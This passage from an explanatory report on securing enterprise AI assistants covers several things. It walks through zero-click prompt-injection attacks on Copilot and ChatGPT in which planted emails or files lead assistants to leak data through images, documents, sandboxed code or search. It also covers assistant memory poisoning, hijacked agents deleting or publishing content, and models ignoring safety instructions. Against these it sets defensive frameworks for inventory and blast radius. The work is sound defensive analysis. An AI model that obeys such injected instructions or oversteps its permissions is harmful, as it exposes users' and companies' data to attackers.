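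This "zero-click" attack still requires the user to do something. The hostile email has no effect until the user asks Copilot for something and Copilot retrieves and reads the email as possibly relevant. People have Copilot so they can ask it for things, so an attacker can expect this to happen sooner or later.

The team that found EchoLeak returned to the same product a year later. By then it belonged to Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security in September 2025. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot on 3 December. As Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, recounts, all three began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary work question. They differed in how the data left:

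- In one, it left through an image in Copilot's answer, which Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- In another, it left through a document that Copilot saved and that one of Microsoft's background services later processed. Microsoft fixed this on 11 November.
- In the third, it left through program code that Copilot ran. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and fixed it first, on 17 September.

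In the Varonis attacks, the entry point stayed roughly the same while the accounts behind it changed. In ReLeak, the entry point, the assistant and the store of work emails, chats and files that Copilot could read all stayed the same, while the channel for getting data out changed. Microsoft had given Copilot the ability to show pictures, write documents and run calculations because customers find these useful, and the researchers found a way to get data out through each one. None of the three was a permission to send messages, so someone who asked only whether Copilot could send email would have missed them all.

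The code attack is a particular problem for anyone who relies on a product's documentation. Copilot is documented as running code in a sandbox with no network access, so running code should not have given data another way out of Copilot. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that this block on outgoing traffic did not hold.

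SearchLeak, which Microsoft fixed in June, also used Bing to carry the data out. Cato reported its own attacks between 29 July and 20 August, and one of them went through Bing. The two faults may have been different, but fixing the first did not stop researchers from using Bing again within a few months.

Microsoft's filters for catching injected instructions blocked none of the three attacks. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That may be fair, but three successes by an experienced team don't show how many cruder attempts the filters stop. Microsoft also fixed these flaws faster than it fixed CoSnitch. It fixed the code flaw four to seven weeks after Cato reported it, and the other two after about twelve to sixteen weeks. Cato knows of no case of anyone using the flaws against a customer.

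A hostile email is easy to deliver, but the assistant receives it as material to read, so the filters and the model's training could both stop it. A hostile link works only if a person clicks it, but the assistant then receives its text as if the user had written it. SearchLeak's link led to a real Microsoft address, so the domain gave little warning and ordinary phishing protection would not have blocked it.

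### ChatGPT's connectors

Researchers have found a similar pattern in ChatGPT, which can also connect to mailboxes, file stores and other services. In January 2026, the security company Radware published a group of attacks on ChatGPT under the name ZombieAgent. The attacks began with hostile instructions in an email or file that ChatGPT read for the user. They could reach services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub, where programmers store code. They could also change ChatGPT's memory, so that the attack continued beyond the original conversation. OpenAI had fixed the flaws in December 2025.

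ZombieAgent resembles the Copilot cases in two ways. First, the user's choice of connectors limited what an attacker could take, as it did in CoSnitch. Second, it got around a restriction prompted by an earlier attack. In 2025 Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, which took data from a connected Gmail account through ChatGPT's research agent. OpenAI restricted the route ShadowLeak used to send data out, and Radware then found another, much as the EchoLeak team did with Copilot.

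The resemblance makes it less likely that the Copilot results come from a quirk of Microsoft's software. It doesn't help rank the two products, because each team of researchers chose its own target and stopped when it had something to report. Ranking them would require running the same attacks on both assistants with the same accounts connected.

### Two real thefts

All these attacks were demonstrations by researchers. Thieves have also used the access that companies give to AI products, and in the best-known case they did not need to fool a model.

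Drift is a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept their customer records, so that it could pass on information from its chats. For each connection, Drift stored an *access token*, a digital key that lets one service into another without a password. In August 2025, thieves stole these tokens.

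That month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thieves had used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the copies for passwords and for keys to other systems. Google said more than 700 organisations might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce ended the access on 20 August by cancelling the tokens.

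The thieves used the tokens directly, without prompt injection, so the companies would have lost the same data even if the chatbot had resisted every hostile instruction. Testing the model would have given no warning, but a list of the systems Drift held credentials for would have shown what a thief could reach.

The cause of the theft was an ordinary security failure, since any product that stores keys to other services can lose them, whether or not it contains a language model. But an assistant is of little use to a company until it has access to the company's data, so adopting one usually means creating more of these keys. A company deciding whether to connect an assistant therefore needs to count the risk of stolen keys as well as the risk of injection.

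There were so many victims because Drift was built into so many businesses. Each customer had connected only its own account, and may have considered that a small decision. One supplier held the tokens for all those accounts, so a single theft gave access to hundreds of them. This was a common-mode failure in which the shared part was the connection rather than the model.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 is harder to interpret. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered that month, described months of preparation. The hackers held sham job interviews, and at some stage they hijacked an AI tool.

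People disagree about how much the AI tool contributed. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), The Jerusalem Post reported the view of Ori Segal, a security executive. He argued that the only new element was the tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, it would be a mistake to treat the whole $6.3 billion as damage done through an AI tool. Sham interviews deceive people, and they would work against a company that had no AI. But the tool could still have been decisive if it gave the hackers access they could not have got otherwise. Settling the question would require knowing what the tool had permission to do and whether the hackers could have done the same things by taking over an employee's account. If they could have, removing the tool would have changed the route of the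 theft but perhaps not its size.

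## Listing what an assistant can reach, and keeping the list current

Questions like the one about Binance's hijacked tool are easier to settle if someone has already written down what the tool could reach. OpenAI recommends that companies keep an inventory of all their agents, including pilots, and record who is accountable for each one, what it is for, which systems and data it can reach, and which actions it can take. To fill in those entries, an administrator has to check the assistant's data stores, tools and memory, the account it acts under, the destinations it can send data to, and any other agents or AI services it can call, and will seldom find all of this on one settings page.

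### Data stores and cross-product search

The obvious entries in the list are the outside services that someone has connected. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, these are in the admin centre under "Connectors", according to *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products. Built-in sources are easier to overlook because nobody had to connect them.

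Microsoft says Copilot draws on the user's emails, files, chats and meetings through a layer called Work IQ, which is on by default for people with a Copilot licence. Microsoft has replaced Copilot's separate work and web tabs with a single switch. When it is on, one answer can combine work data, web pages and attached files. Google made a similar change to its office suite, Workspace, in April 2026. According to Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026), all of the Gemini assistant's tasks there draw on Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive, so users no longer have to supply the background themselves. More than a million companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to *AI in the Enterprise* (2026).

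Separate products used to keep data apart in practice. A person looking for a colleague's salary had to guess whether it was in an email, a spreadsheet or a chat, then open that product and search for the right word. Now the person can search all three with one question, without matching the exact wording. In Microsoft's example, a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work also looks for words such as "elated" and "amazed".

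Both companies say that their assistants retrieve only what the user already has permission to see. But searching used to take effort, which probably protected many badly secured files. The assistants now do the searching for users, and SearchLeak showed that an attacker who hijacks an assistant can use it the same way.

The switches for these sources are easy to misread. An administrator can turn off Drive as a source for Gemini, but according to Google's Privacy Hub, updated in October 2026, this only stops Gemini from actively searching Drive. Gemini can still read a file that the user links to or has open, so an inventory that recorded "Drive: off" would be wrong. Microsoft's organisation-wide index of SharePoint files has no off switch. An administrator can exclude a particular site, but this also stops staff from finding its files through ordinary Microsoft search. Microsoft suggests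 doing this only for sensitive material such as payroll.

Many companies attach sensitivity labels to files to mark them as confidential, and these labels can also encrypt the files. Microsoft warns that Copilot Chat does not recognise labels or encryption on data from outside sources accessed through plugins and connectors. It expects this to matter rarely, since such data seldom has labels, but names its analytics product Power BI as an exception.

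A connected file store also contains other people's files. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) pointed out that connecting an app to a cloud drive also exposes the files that colleagues have shared with the user, and that storage providers gave those colleagues no way to prevent it. At the time, one security company reported that users had shared 37.2% of their documents with at least one other person. The figure is old, but an assistant connected to a drive today raises the same problem.

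By default, Google restricts Gemini in one risky case, when people outside the organisation can open the document it is working in. Gemini then does not draw on the company's Drive and Gmail unless the user changes the search settings.

### Files that too many people can open

Both assistants follow existing permissions, so anything shared by mistake becomes part of their footprint. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes Copilot as a search engine for everything that employees "technically have access to", which may be far more than anyone intended. Microsoft offers administrators reports that help find the causes, such as a folder that no longer follows its site's restrictions, a public link, or access given to too large a group. Another tool finds sites that nobody uses or owns any more.

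This problem became public before the attacks on Copilot did. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a November 2024 news report that Copilot customers had found that the assistant could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) estimates the extent of over-sharing. The company, which sells tools for finding and fixing over-sharing, analysed its customers' data from January to June 2025. On average, 57% of the records that customers had shared across the whole organisation contained sensitive information, rising to 71% in financial services. Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation.

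The last number is less alarming than it looks. Organisations averaged only a little over 3,000 interactions with Copilot, which means nearly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. That is more than anyone would read in an answer, so "accessed" presumably includes records that Copilot searched but never displayed. Concentric AI also left out values below 1,000, which would raise the averages, because it assumed those customers had already dealt with the problem. The 57% is a share of the records already open to everyone, so it does not show how much of a company's sensitive data is exposed.

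According to Microsoft, if a file has a link open to the whole company, Copilot can find it for a person only after that person has used the link. Using the link adds the file to that person's own index, not to the organisation-wide one. Broad permissions on a SharePoint site are a bigger problem, because the organisation-wide index covers the site's files and Copilot can return them to anyone who has access.

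A 2026 survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders suggests that companies have already had trouble controlling what AI tools can reach. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, ran the survey. *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data* (HCAMag) reports that 29% of respondents said AI tools had surfaced sensitive internal data that the tools should not have been able to access, and another 8% did not know whether this had happened. A single misplaced file could count as an incident, so the 29% may include many minor cases. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) adds that 93% were confident in their governance of Microsoft 365, but only 51% had completed an organisation-wide review after switching on the AI tools. The 51% figure is harder to dismiss, because respondents had little reason to hide a review they had done.

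### Tools and their separate actions

The inventory has to list the actions an assistant can take in each product, because an entry that reads "Slack: connected" leaves out most of what matters for assessing risk. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering a service carry different risks, even if they all belong to one product.

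PromptArmor's guide explains where to find each assistant's connection settings. In ChatGPT's workspace settings, administrators can allow all of an app's actions, only those that read data, or a custom selection. In Claude, each tool has a setting to always allow it, require approval or block it. For Copilot's connectors, the guide lists only a switch for each source and a way to limit the source to certain users.

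The full list of a connector's actions can be surprising. A mail connector may be able to forward and delete messages as well as send them. A connector for document libraries may be able to create sharing links and change who can open a file. An assistant that misused it could undo an administrator's work to restrict access to over-shared files.

Tools labelled "read-only" can still have outside effects, though people often stop checking when they see that label. A search tool sends the search terms to whoever runs the service, and a hijacked assistant could put private data in them. A tool that reads email may also download attachments for the model to read, and an attachment can contain malware. PromptArmor therefore advises administrators to look for outside effects even in connectors described as read-only.

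### Whose account the assistant uses

The same tool reaches different data depending on the account behind it. There are three common arrangements.

Copilot and Gemini act with the access rights of the person using them. This gives nobody access to new files, but Copilot can reach far more when used by a finance director than by an intern, and a single inventory entry for "Copilot" doesn't show this difference. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the assistant took an action. OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity distinct from any employee's and recording on whose behalf it acted.

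An agent can instead have its own account. One that checks invoices might be able to read purchase orders and a single folder, and nothing else. A hijacker would then get only that access, regardless of who was using the agent. But everyone allowed to use the agent shares its access, so the company has to control who can use it.

An agent with its own account can still have broad access. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), a study of the market for third-party Microsoft 365 apps, which has thousands of entries, found that many apps request access across a customer's whole organisation, such as permission to read and change its entire directory. App listings also disclosed permissions inconsistently, so an administrator can't rely on them and needs to check which permissions the company granted.

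In the third arrangement, the agent uses its creator's access rights for every user. Suppose an HR manager builds an agent to answer questions about holiday policy and connects it to the department's files with their own login. A new employee who asks about holidays is then searching with the manager's access. No file's permissions have changed, so a report on who can open the salary spreadsheet would not list the new employee. The problem is the same as with Hardy's compiler, and the manager is in the position of the company that installed it. If the manager later moves to a job with wider access, the agent's reach grows for all its users, even though nobody has edited it.

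The third arrangement is the hardest to justify for a shared agent. A narrow account usually suits a fixed task better, while a personal assistant that summarises its owner's inbox needs the owner's rights. The assessor has to check whose login each connection uses to find out which arrangement applies.

Shared caches, retrieval systems and models trained on company data can also make one department's information available to another, according to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research. Checking each user's file permissions would not reveal this, because these systems hold the data outside the original file.

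### Outward destinations

PromptArmor points out that most AI applications can send data out before anyone adds a connector, because they can fetch web pages. Assessors tend to look for email and messaging instead when they ask where data can go.

Ordinary use also sends some information out. In an example from an earlier version of Microsoft's privacy documentation, a user asks Copilot for a report on a company called Fabrikam because their employer is considering buying it. Copilot sends Bing two searches, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", without the user's or employer's identifier. The request stays inside Microsoft 365. Plugins can receive more, because Copilot bases its queries to them on the request, the user's history with Copilot and data the user can access. The administrator can see in the admin centre what data access each plugin requires, but has to read the plugin's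 own terms to learn what happens to the data afterwards.

The environment where an assistant runs code also belongs on the list, even if the provider describes it as isolated. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) reported a path from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet through which users' messages and uploaded files could have leaked. Cato later found that Copilot's code environment could leak data too. An inventory can record such an environment as "isolated according to the provider", which is more accurate than leaving it out.

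### Memory and saved conversations

An assistant's memory can contain data from any of its other connections. Tenable, another security company, found that ChatGPT's memory was on by default. ChatGPT could save details it classified as important without the user asking. Projects, which group related chats and files, can also carry private material from one session to the next.

Saved conversations are a separate store with their own settings. In the Gemini app, Google keeps them for 18 months by default, and administrators can choose 3 or 36 months instead. Even with history turned off, new chats stay in the account for up to 72 hours. For Gemini's side panel in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps, administrators can choose to keep conversations indefinitely. Administrators can use Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, to search Copilot's history and set how long to keep it.

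An assistant can keep data from a service after the service is disconnected, which people often overlook. If it has summarised a mailbox, the summary may remain in its history or memory after someone removes the connector. CoSnitch showed that a false entry planted in the memory can also remain. For this reason, OpenAI recommends isolating and reviewing whatever an agent keeps between tasks.

### Other agents and hidden connections

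If one agent can call another, it can bring about whatever the second agent has permission to do. The assessor has to follow the calls from one agent to the next, since each may use a different account. Copilot administrators can decide which agents to allow and can review their permissions and data access, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

Some AI services that an assistant calls do not look like agents. Many software companies have added AI features to their products and now offer those features through their connectors. A user who asks Claude to search meeting recordings may be sending the question to Zoom, whose own AI then answers it. In *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 were likely to call a second AI service.

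PromptArmor based this result on a judgement about what the tools do and did not observe the traffic. The result also looks smaller when counted by tool, since PromptArmor flagged 386 of 7,517 tools, or about 5%. A company could therefore keep most of these connectors and block only the flagged tools. PromptArmor flagged 5 of 20 tools in Box, a file storage service, but 6 of 8, including search, in Glean, a workplace search product.

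A connector on the list may still be safe if the second AI service it uses handles data well, but the customer may never have approved that service. According to PromptArmor, Zoom can pass data to any of twelve subcontractors and uses ten families of models. The data may go to a country the customer's contract does not cover, or a supplier may keep it longer than the customer expects. Zoom could also change the model without the customer noticing.

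Customers can discover a second AI service by asking the vendor, but they could not have discovered the connection that Check Point Research reported in September 2026 that way. ChatGPT runs code for its users in containers, which are meant to keep each user's work separate. Check Point found that containers belonging to different accounts could reach the same internal service. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that in one test, ChatGPT retrieved email from one account's connected Gmail and passed it to a session in another account. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the service out of use.

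No customer could have listed that service in an inventory, because it was inside OpenAI's own systems. Customers' inventories are limited in this way, which is a reason to ask providers which systems their customers share. An inventory would still have shown which connected accounts were at stake.

### Connectors that change after approval

Even a complete list can go out of date within weeks. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already live on the two assistants. Between mid-May and the end of June 2026, 931 of them (37%) changed, and the 2,517 connectors together gained 1,686 tools.

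Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. The number that could write data rose from 3 to 10, and the number that could delete or overwrite it rose from none to 4. Slack's connector went from 14 tools to 32, with new ones for inviting people to channels and for editing and deleting messages. An administrator who approved either connector in early May would have approved it when it had far fewer tools.

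PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if these numbers alarm readers. The nine minutes in the title is the average time between changes across all the connectors combined. A single connector changed about once every 16 days on average, and even that average is misleading, because most did not change at all while a few changed constantly. Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, had 310 changes. The study tracked what connectors offered but did not measure how many customers had the new tools switched on.

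Many of the changes were probably minor. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions, some of which may only have fixed unclear wording. But models use these descriptions to decide when to call a tool, so a new sentence can change what an assistant does. Over the six weeks, only 21 connectors went from read-only to being able to create, edit or delete content, and another 12 individual tools changed from reading to writing. In these cases, an approval given for read access came to cover write access too.

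The platforms changed too. ChatGPT introduced a way for connectors to add general instructions to the model's input, and 283 connectors were using it by the end of June. Most of these instructions helped the model use the connector properly. One connector, from the company Aleph, included an instruction to send feedback whenever a tool gave poor results, and PromptArmor noted that this feedback could include sensitive data the user was working on.

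### What should prompt a new review

Auditing every change in affordances, as Sharkey and colleagues proposed, would be hard to sustain at this rate. OpenAI's guidance of August 2026 is more selective. It recommends reviewing an agent again when it gains something that could change its impact, and names four such changes. Each can happen in ways that are easy to miss:

- *New tools.* The agent may gain a tool when someone adds a connector, but also when an existing connector offers a new action or destination after an update.
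- *New data access.* Someone may connect another file store. The account behind the agent may also gain wider permissions, for example because its owner has changed jobs.
- *More autonomy.* A team may remove an approval step, or let an agent that used to wait for a request run on a schedule.
- *A new execution environment.* An agent that moves from a provider's servers to an employee's laptop may be able to run commands there and open local files.

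OpenAI advises companies to keep newly added actions unavailable until the connector's owner has reviewed them. In ChatGPT, administrators who have chosen a custom selection of an app's actions can set whether later additions start enabled, disabled, or enabled only if they are read-only. The last option would have kept Dropbox's new write tools off while allowing new search tools, although a search tool can still leak data. PromptArmor's guide lists no equivalent setting for Claude or Copilot, so their administrators may have to compare the current list of tools with an earlier copy.

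Stricter reviews can make the inventory less complete. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools that their company does not govern at all, and the inventory will not list those tools. So it makes sense for reviewers to spend more time on a connector that has just gained the power to delete files than on one with a reworded description. They also need to consider any new action together with the agent's existing ones, because two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination.

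OpenAI's checklist does not list a change of model as a trigger. A new model can do different things with the same permissions, so the inventory should record which model each assistant uses and when that model last changed.

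## Estimating the damage a mistaken or hijacked assistant could do

One quick check is whether an assistant has properties that are dangerous in combination. In June 2025, Willison named three that together let an attacker steal data and called them the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (anything the model reads that an outsider could have written or altered), and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the assistant look up private data and send it to the attacker.

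It doesn't matter how many connectors supply the three properties. Willison describes a single GitHub connector that had all of them. It could read issues on public projects, which an attacker could have filed. It could also read the user's private code and publish proposed changes to a project. An administrator who approved only that connector would have completed the trifecta.

Willison also lists attacks of this kind on more than a dozen products. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route through which the data left, which removes one of the three properties. When a company connects tools from several suppliers, no single vendor can do this for it.

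The trifecta concerns only data theft. An assistant that can read and delete mail but can't send anything out lacks the third property, yet a hostile email could make it empty the mailbox. An assistant that reads nothing from outsiders lacks the second property, but it could still delete the wrong folder by misunderstanding its owner.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of damage. It also uses three properties, which Meta labels with letters:

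- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants agents to have at most two of these properties in any one session. If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check them.

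Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the contents of the inbox. The developer can stop the attack by removing any one of the properties. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the spam never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment with no real mail, there is nothing worth stealing. If it can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked them, the attacker doesn't receive the data. An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before opening any internal systems.

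Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covers tools that change things as well as tools that leak information. However, Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe. Willison soon objected on Hacker News, posting as simonw, that this combination can do harm even without access to anything private. An agent that reads the web and posts to a company's public account might have no secrets to leak, but a hostile page could make it publish something false or offensive.

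Meta could reply that the public account is itself a "sensitive system", so the agent has all three properties. Whether it does depends on how broadly a company reads property B. If B includes every system where an unwanted change would cause harm, the gap mostly closes, but many more agents then need supervision.

The rule also permits agents that could do great damage by mistake. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change the production systems customers depend on and reads only material from trusted authors. It has properties B and C, so the rule lets it work without a person approving each step. If it misdiagnoses a fault, it could break a service with no attacker involved. Meta states that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. According to Interview Kickstart, a Meta engineer followed an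 internal agent's bad advice in March 2026 and exposed data to unauthorised employees for two hours.

Willison and Meta each consider one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run several. Suppose one agent reads web pages and saves notes to a shared folder, while another reads that folder and can send company mail. A web page's author can influence the second agent through the notes, even though that agent reads only an internal folder. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewers should consider what an agent's permissions allow when combined with those of any agent it can influence. Parisel includes agents that can't open sensitive files but can approve someone else's access to them. A forbidden combination can also be spread across sessions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a system that blocks such combinations within a session, and an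 attack got through by reading data in one session and sending it in another.

A check of this kind can show that theft or sabotage is possible, but not how much damage either could do. For example, it does not distinguish a mailbox full of newsletters from one full of merger plans.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide of August 2026 offers three measures for comparing deployments:

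- The *reachable surface* is everything an agent can get to, including the places it can send data.
- The *effective blast radius* is the harm that remains possible after the company has enforced its security controls.
- The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent may be able to read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company, so its reachable surface is broad. In this example, the company requires a person to approve each message before it is sent.

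The agent's maximum completed effect can be worse than an unsent draft, even when its messages need approval. OpenAI points out that the approval does not undo the sensitive read or stop the agent from disclosing what it read through another permitted path. If the agent can also open web pages, for instance, it might put a customer's details in a web address and send them out with no message for anyone to approve. The maximum completed effect would then be a leak of any record the agent can open. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data the agent can read and the ways it can affect the outside world.

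The approval step works better in OpenAI's example of a coding agent. A developer asks it to fix a bug in a private project, where a file contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent can propose changes but can't merge them into the main code, and the project's rules block unsafe ones. A hijacked agent could waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing would reach production without another decision. Unlike in the customer-case example, the controls cover the way a code change would cause harm. They would do less to protect any secrets in the project, and OpenAI also limits outgoing connections to help contain the attack.

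When estimating the effective blast radius, an assessor should subtract only the controls that still work when the model misbehaves, and should assume that any control written only into the model's instructions will fail. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and Muruaga makes the same point about approvals. Telling a model to "always ask before deleting" is not equivalent to having separate software block the deletion until someone approves it, because the model may ignore the instruction.

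An assessor can also underestimate the maximum completed effect by looking at one action at a time. An agent that can pay invoices of up to $500 each without approval can lose much more than $500 if nothing limits the number of payments. OpenAI lists repeated actions as a separate type of failure because they can run up costs or disrupt a service.

Some effects are much easier to repair than others. OpenAI asks assessors to identify outcomes that are irreversible, costly or regulated, and those that would be hard to detect. A mistaken edit to a document with saved versions may take a minute to fix. Sending the same document to a stranger can't be undone, though it might look like a smaller event in the logs because it changes nothing in the company's files.

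### Anthropic's four questions

Clinton says Anthropic reviews a proposed agent by asking what untrusted content it takes in, what actions it can take and on whose behalf, how large the blast radius would be if it were misaligned, and what the reviewers would be able to observe. For blast radius, Clinton suggests a quick calculation of "scope X severity". Scope might range from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly or annoyance to a data exposure or a true incident. Clinton attaches no numbers to these levels, so the multiplication is a reminder to consider both scope and severity.

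Anthropic applied the questions to an agent that helps its engineers respond when a service fails. It could read production logs, open a channel in the messaging service Slack and run the response there, and draft a report afterwards in Google Docs. Clinton published these answers:

| Question | Answer for the incident-response agent |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None. The agent read Anthropic's own logs and internal Slack, so an injection would need an insider or a compromised account. |
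| Actions | It could read everywhere, but write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact external endpoints. |
| Blast radius | The worst outcome the reviewers could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an incident channel that was already locked down. |
| Observability | Every action went to the company's security monitoring system, so anything unexpected would surface in minutes. |

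If outsiders' text does get into the logs, the first answer is wrong and the agent has all three of Meta's properties, since it also reads production systems and changes state by posting messages and creating documents. The Rule of Two would then require supervision. The agent would still lack the full lethal trifecta, because it could not contact anything outside the company. The two checks give different results because Meta counts internal changes, while Willison counts only ways for data to leave.

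The answer about blast radius is more useful here because it depends much less on whether an attacker can reach the model. The logs contained no personal data, and the agent had nowhere outside the company to send them. Even if the reviewers were wrong and an attacker could use the logs to inject instructions, the attacker would have found little to steal and had no direct way to get it out.

But the reviewers reported the worst outcome they "could construct", and they might not have thought of everything. Slack messages can affect whoever reads them, including other agents. After a model upgrade, this agent began asking another agent to write code changes, which the original answer had not included. A reviewer can partly guard against such omissions by asking who reads each channel and what those readers have permission to do.

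Observability can limit the damage as well as help explain it later. Clinton cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report that found organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. An agent could do a lot of damage in that time. Quick detection can stop an agent after it has altered ten records instead of a thousand, but it helps less with a single disclosure that takes a second.

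### Blast radius as a budget

Two papers from 2026 give mathematical definitions of blast radius, and they measure different things. Muruaga's is the set of resources that an agent can still use. Each resource has a weight between 0 and 1, which represents how much damage could follow from using it, and each session has a ceiling. The agent's actions use up part of this budget. A resource stays in the set if the agent has permission to use it and its weight fits what remains:

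weight of the resource ≤ ceiling − budget already spent

Suppose an agent has permission to use three resources with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and its ceiling is 0.5. At the start it can reach the first two. If it uses the second, 0.2 of its ceiling remains, so it can then reach only the first.

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula can't produce real ones. In Muruaga's design, the organisation's security infrastructure assigns the weights when the organisation deploys the agent. The ceiling comes from the organisation's business-impact analysis, its estimate of how much harm a failure in that kind of task would do. So the people who own the data and run the business process have to make these judgments, and the agent can't change them.

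Muruaga suggests calculating each weight from three scores between 0 and 1: how many people or systems the resource affects, how hard the damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. By default, the first two count for 40% each and sensitivity for 20%. Muruaga's illustrative weights are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an external email and 0.88 for a production database.

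The order depends on the percentages. If a company weighted sensitivity at 60% and the other two factors at 20% each, the customer record would rise to 0.86 and the database would fall to 0.84, moving the customer record from third place to first. A hospital and an online shop might reasonably choose different percentages, so their scores would not be comparable.

Muruaga also proves that the set of reachable resources can't grow when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives only permissions that the first one had. Its ceiling can't be higher than the first agent's, and the budget already used still counts against it, so it never has more budget left than the first agent had. Muruaga suggests cutting the ceiling to 70% of its previous value at each handoff. If the first agent's ceiling is 0.5, the second agent's would be 0.35 and the third's 0.245. In the example with three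 resources, the second agent could still use the resource weighted 0.3, but the third agent could not.

The proof works for any weights that stay the same along the chain, and Muruaga acknowledges that the specific values affect only how tight the limit is. If a company mistakenly gives its payroll database a weight of 0.05, almost every agent with permission to use the database can reach it. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that delegation won't make matters worse.

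A single budget may also be awkward for repetitive work. If opening a customer record adds 0.72 to the total, an agent that opens twenty in a session needs a ceiling of at least 14.4, which is more than enough to let it use the production database. The company would have to block access to the database some other way, most simply by denying the agent permission. Adding up weights also misses harmful combinations. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable even when doing both would be a leak. Muruaga handles this with a separate list of forbidden combinations, which someone also has to write.

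### Blast radius as expected disruption

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, define blast radius as an amount of disruption. Their system, GuardedAct, is for agents that repair large online services, which usually consist of many small programs that depend on each other. Restarting one of these programs may fix a fault but also slow down others that need it. For each proposed repair, GuardedAct considers the services within three steps of the target and adds up:

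damage = sum of (weight of each service × its chance of degradation)

A repair might affect two services, one with a weight of 0.6 and a 0.5 chance of degradation, and the other with a weight of 0.3 and a 0.2 chance. The result is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. These inputs are also illustrative.

Operators can measure some of the real inputs. Ordinary monitoring can supply a service's weight, which is its request rate scaled to between 0 and 1. Operators also need an accurate map of which services depend on which. The chance of degradation comes from a simulation that replays recent activity and applies the repair to a simplified copy of the system. GuardedAct counts a service as degraded if its slowest responses take more than 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. The "chance" is the share of the simulated period that the service spends degraded, so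 with the default period of 60 seconds, a value of 0.5 means 30 seconds of degradation.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a sample social network, with five types of fault and 100 trials of each. When a language model carried out its own repairs directly, 25.6% of the services that had been working performed worse afterwards. With GuardedAct, this fell to 5.2%, and the share of trials in which the network recovered rose from 64% to 87.4%. However, GuardedAct referred 35% of actions to a person.

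In another version, Cai and colleagues restricted the model to five types of repair, such as restarting a service or undoing a configuration change, and ran no simulation to estimate damage. This restriction alone reduced the damage from 25.6% to 14.2%, more than half of the total reduction.

GuardedAct also labels each repair as low, medium or high risk, dividing the scores at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of 50 past incidents. The labels are therefore relative to the company's own history. If its past repairs were mostly dangerous, another dangerous one could still be labeled low risk.

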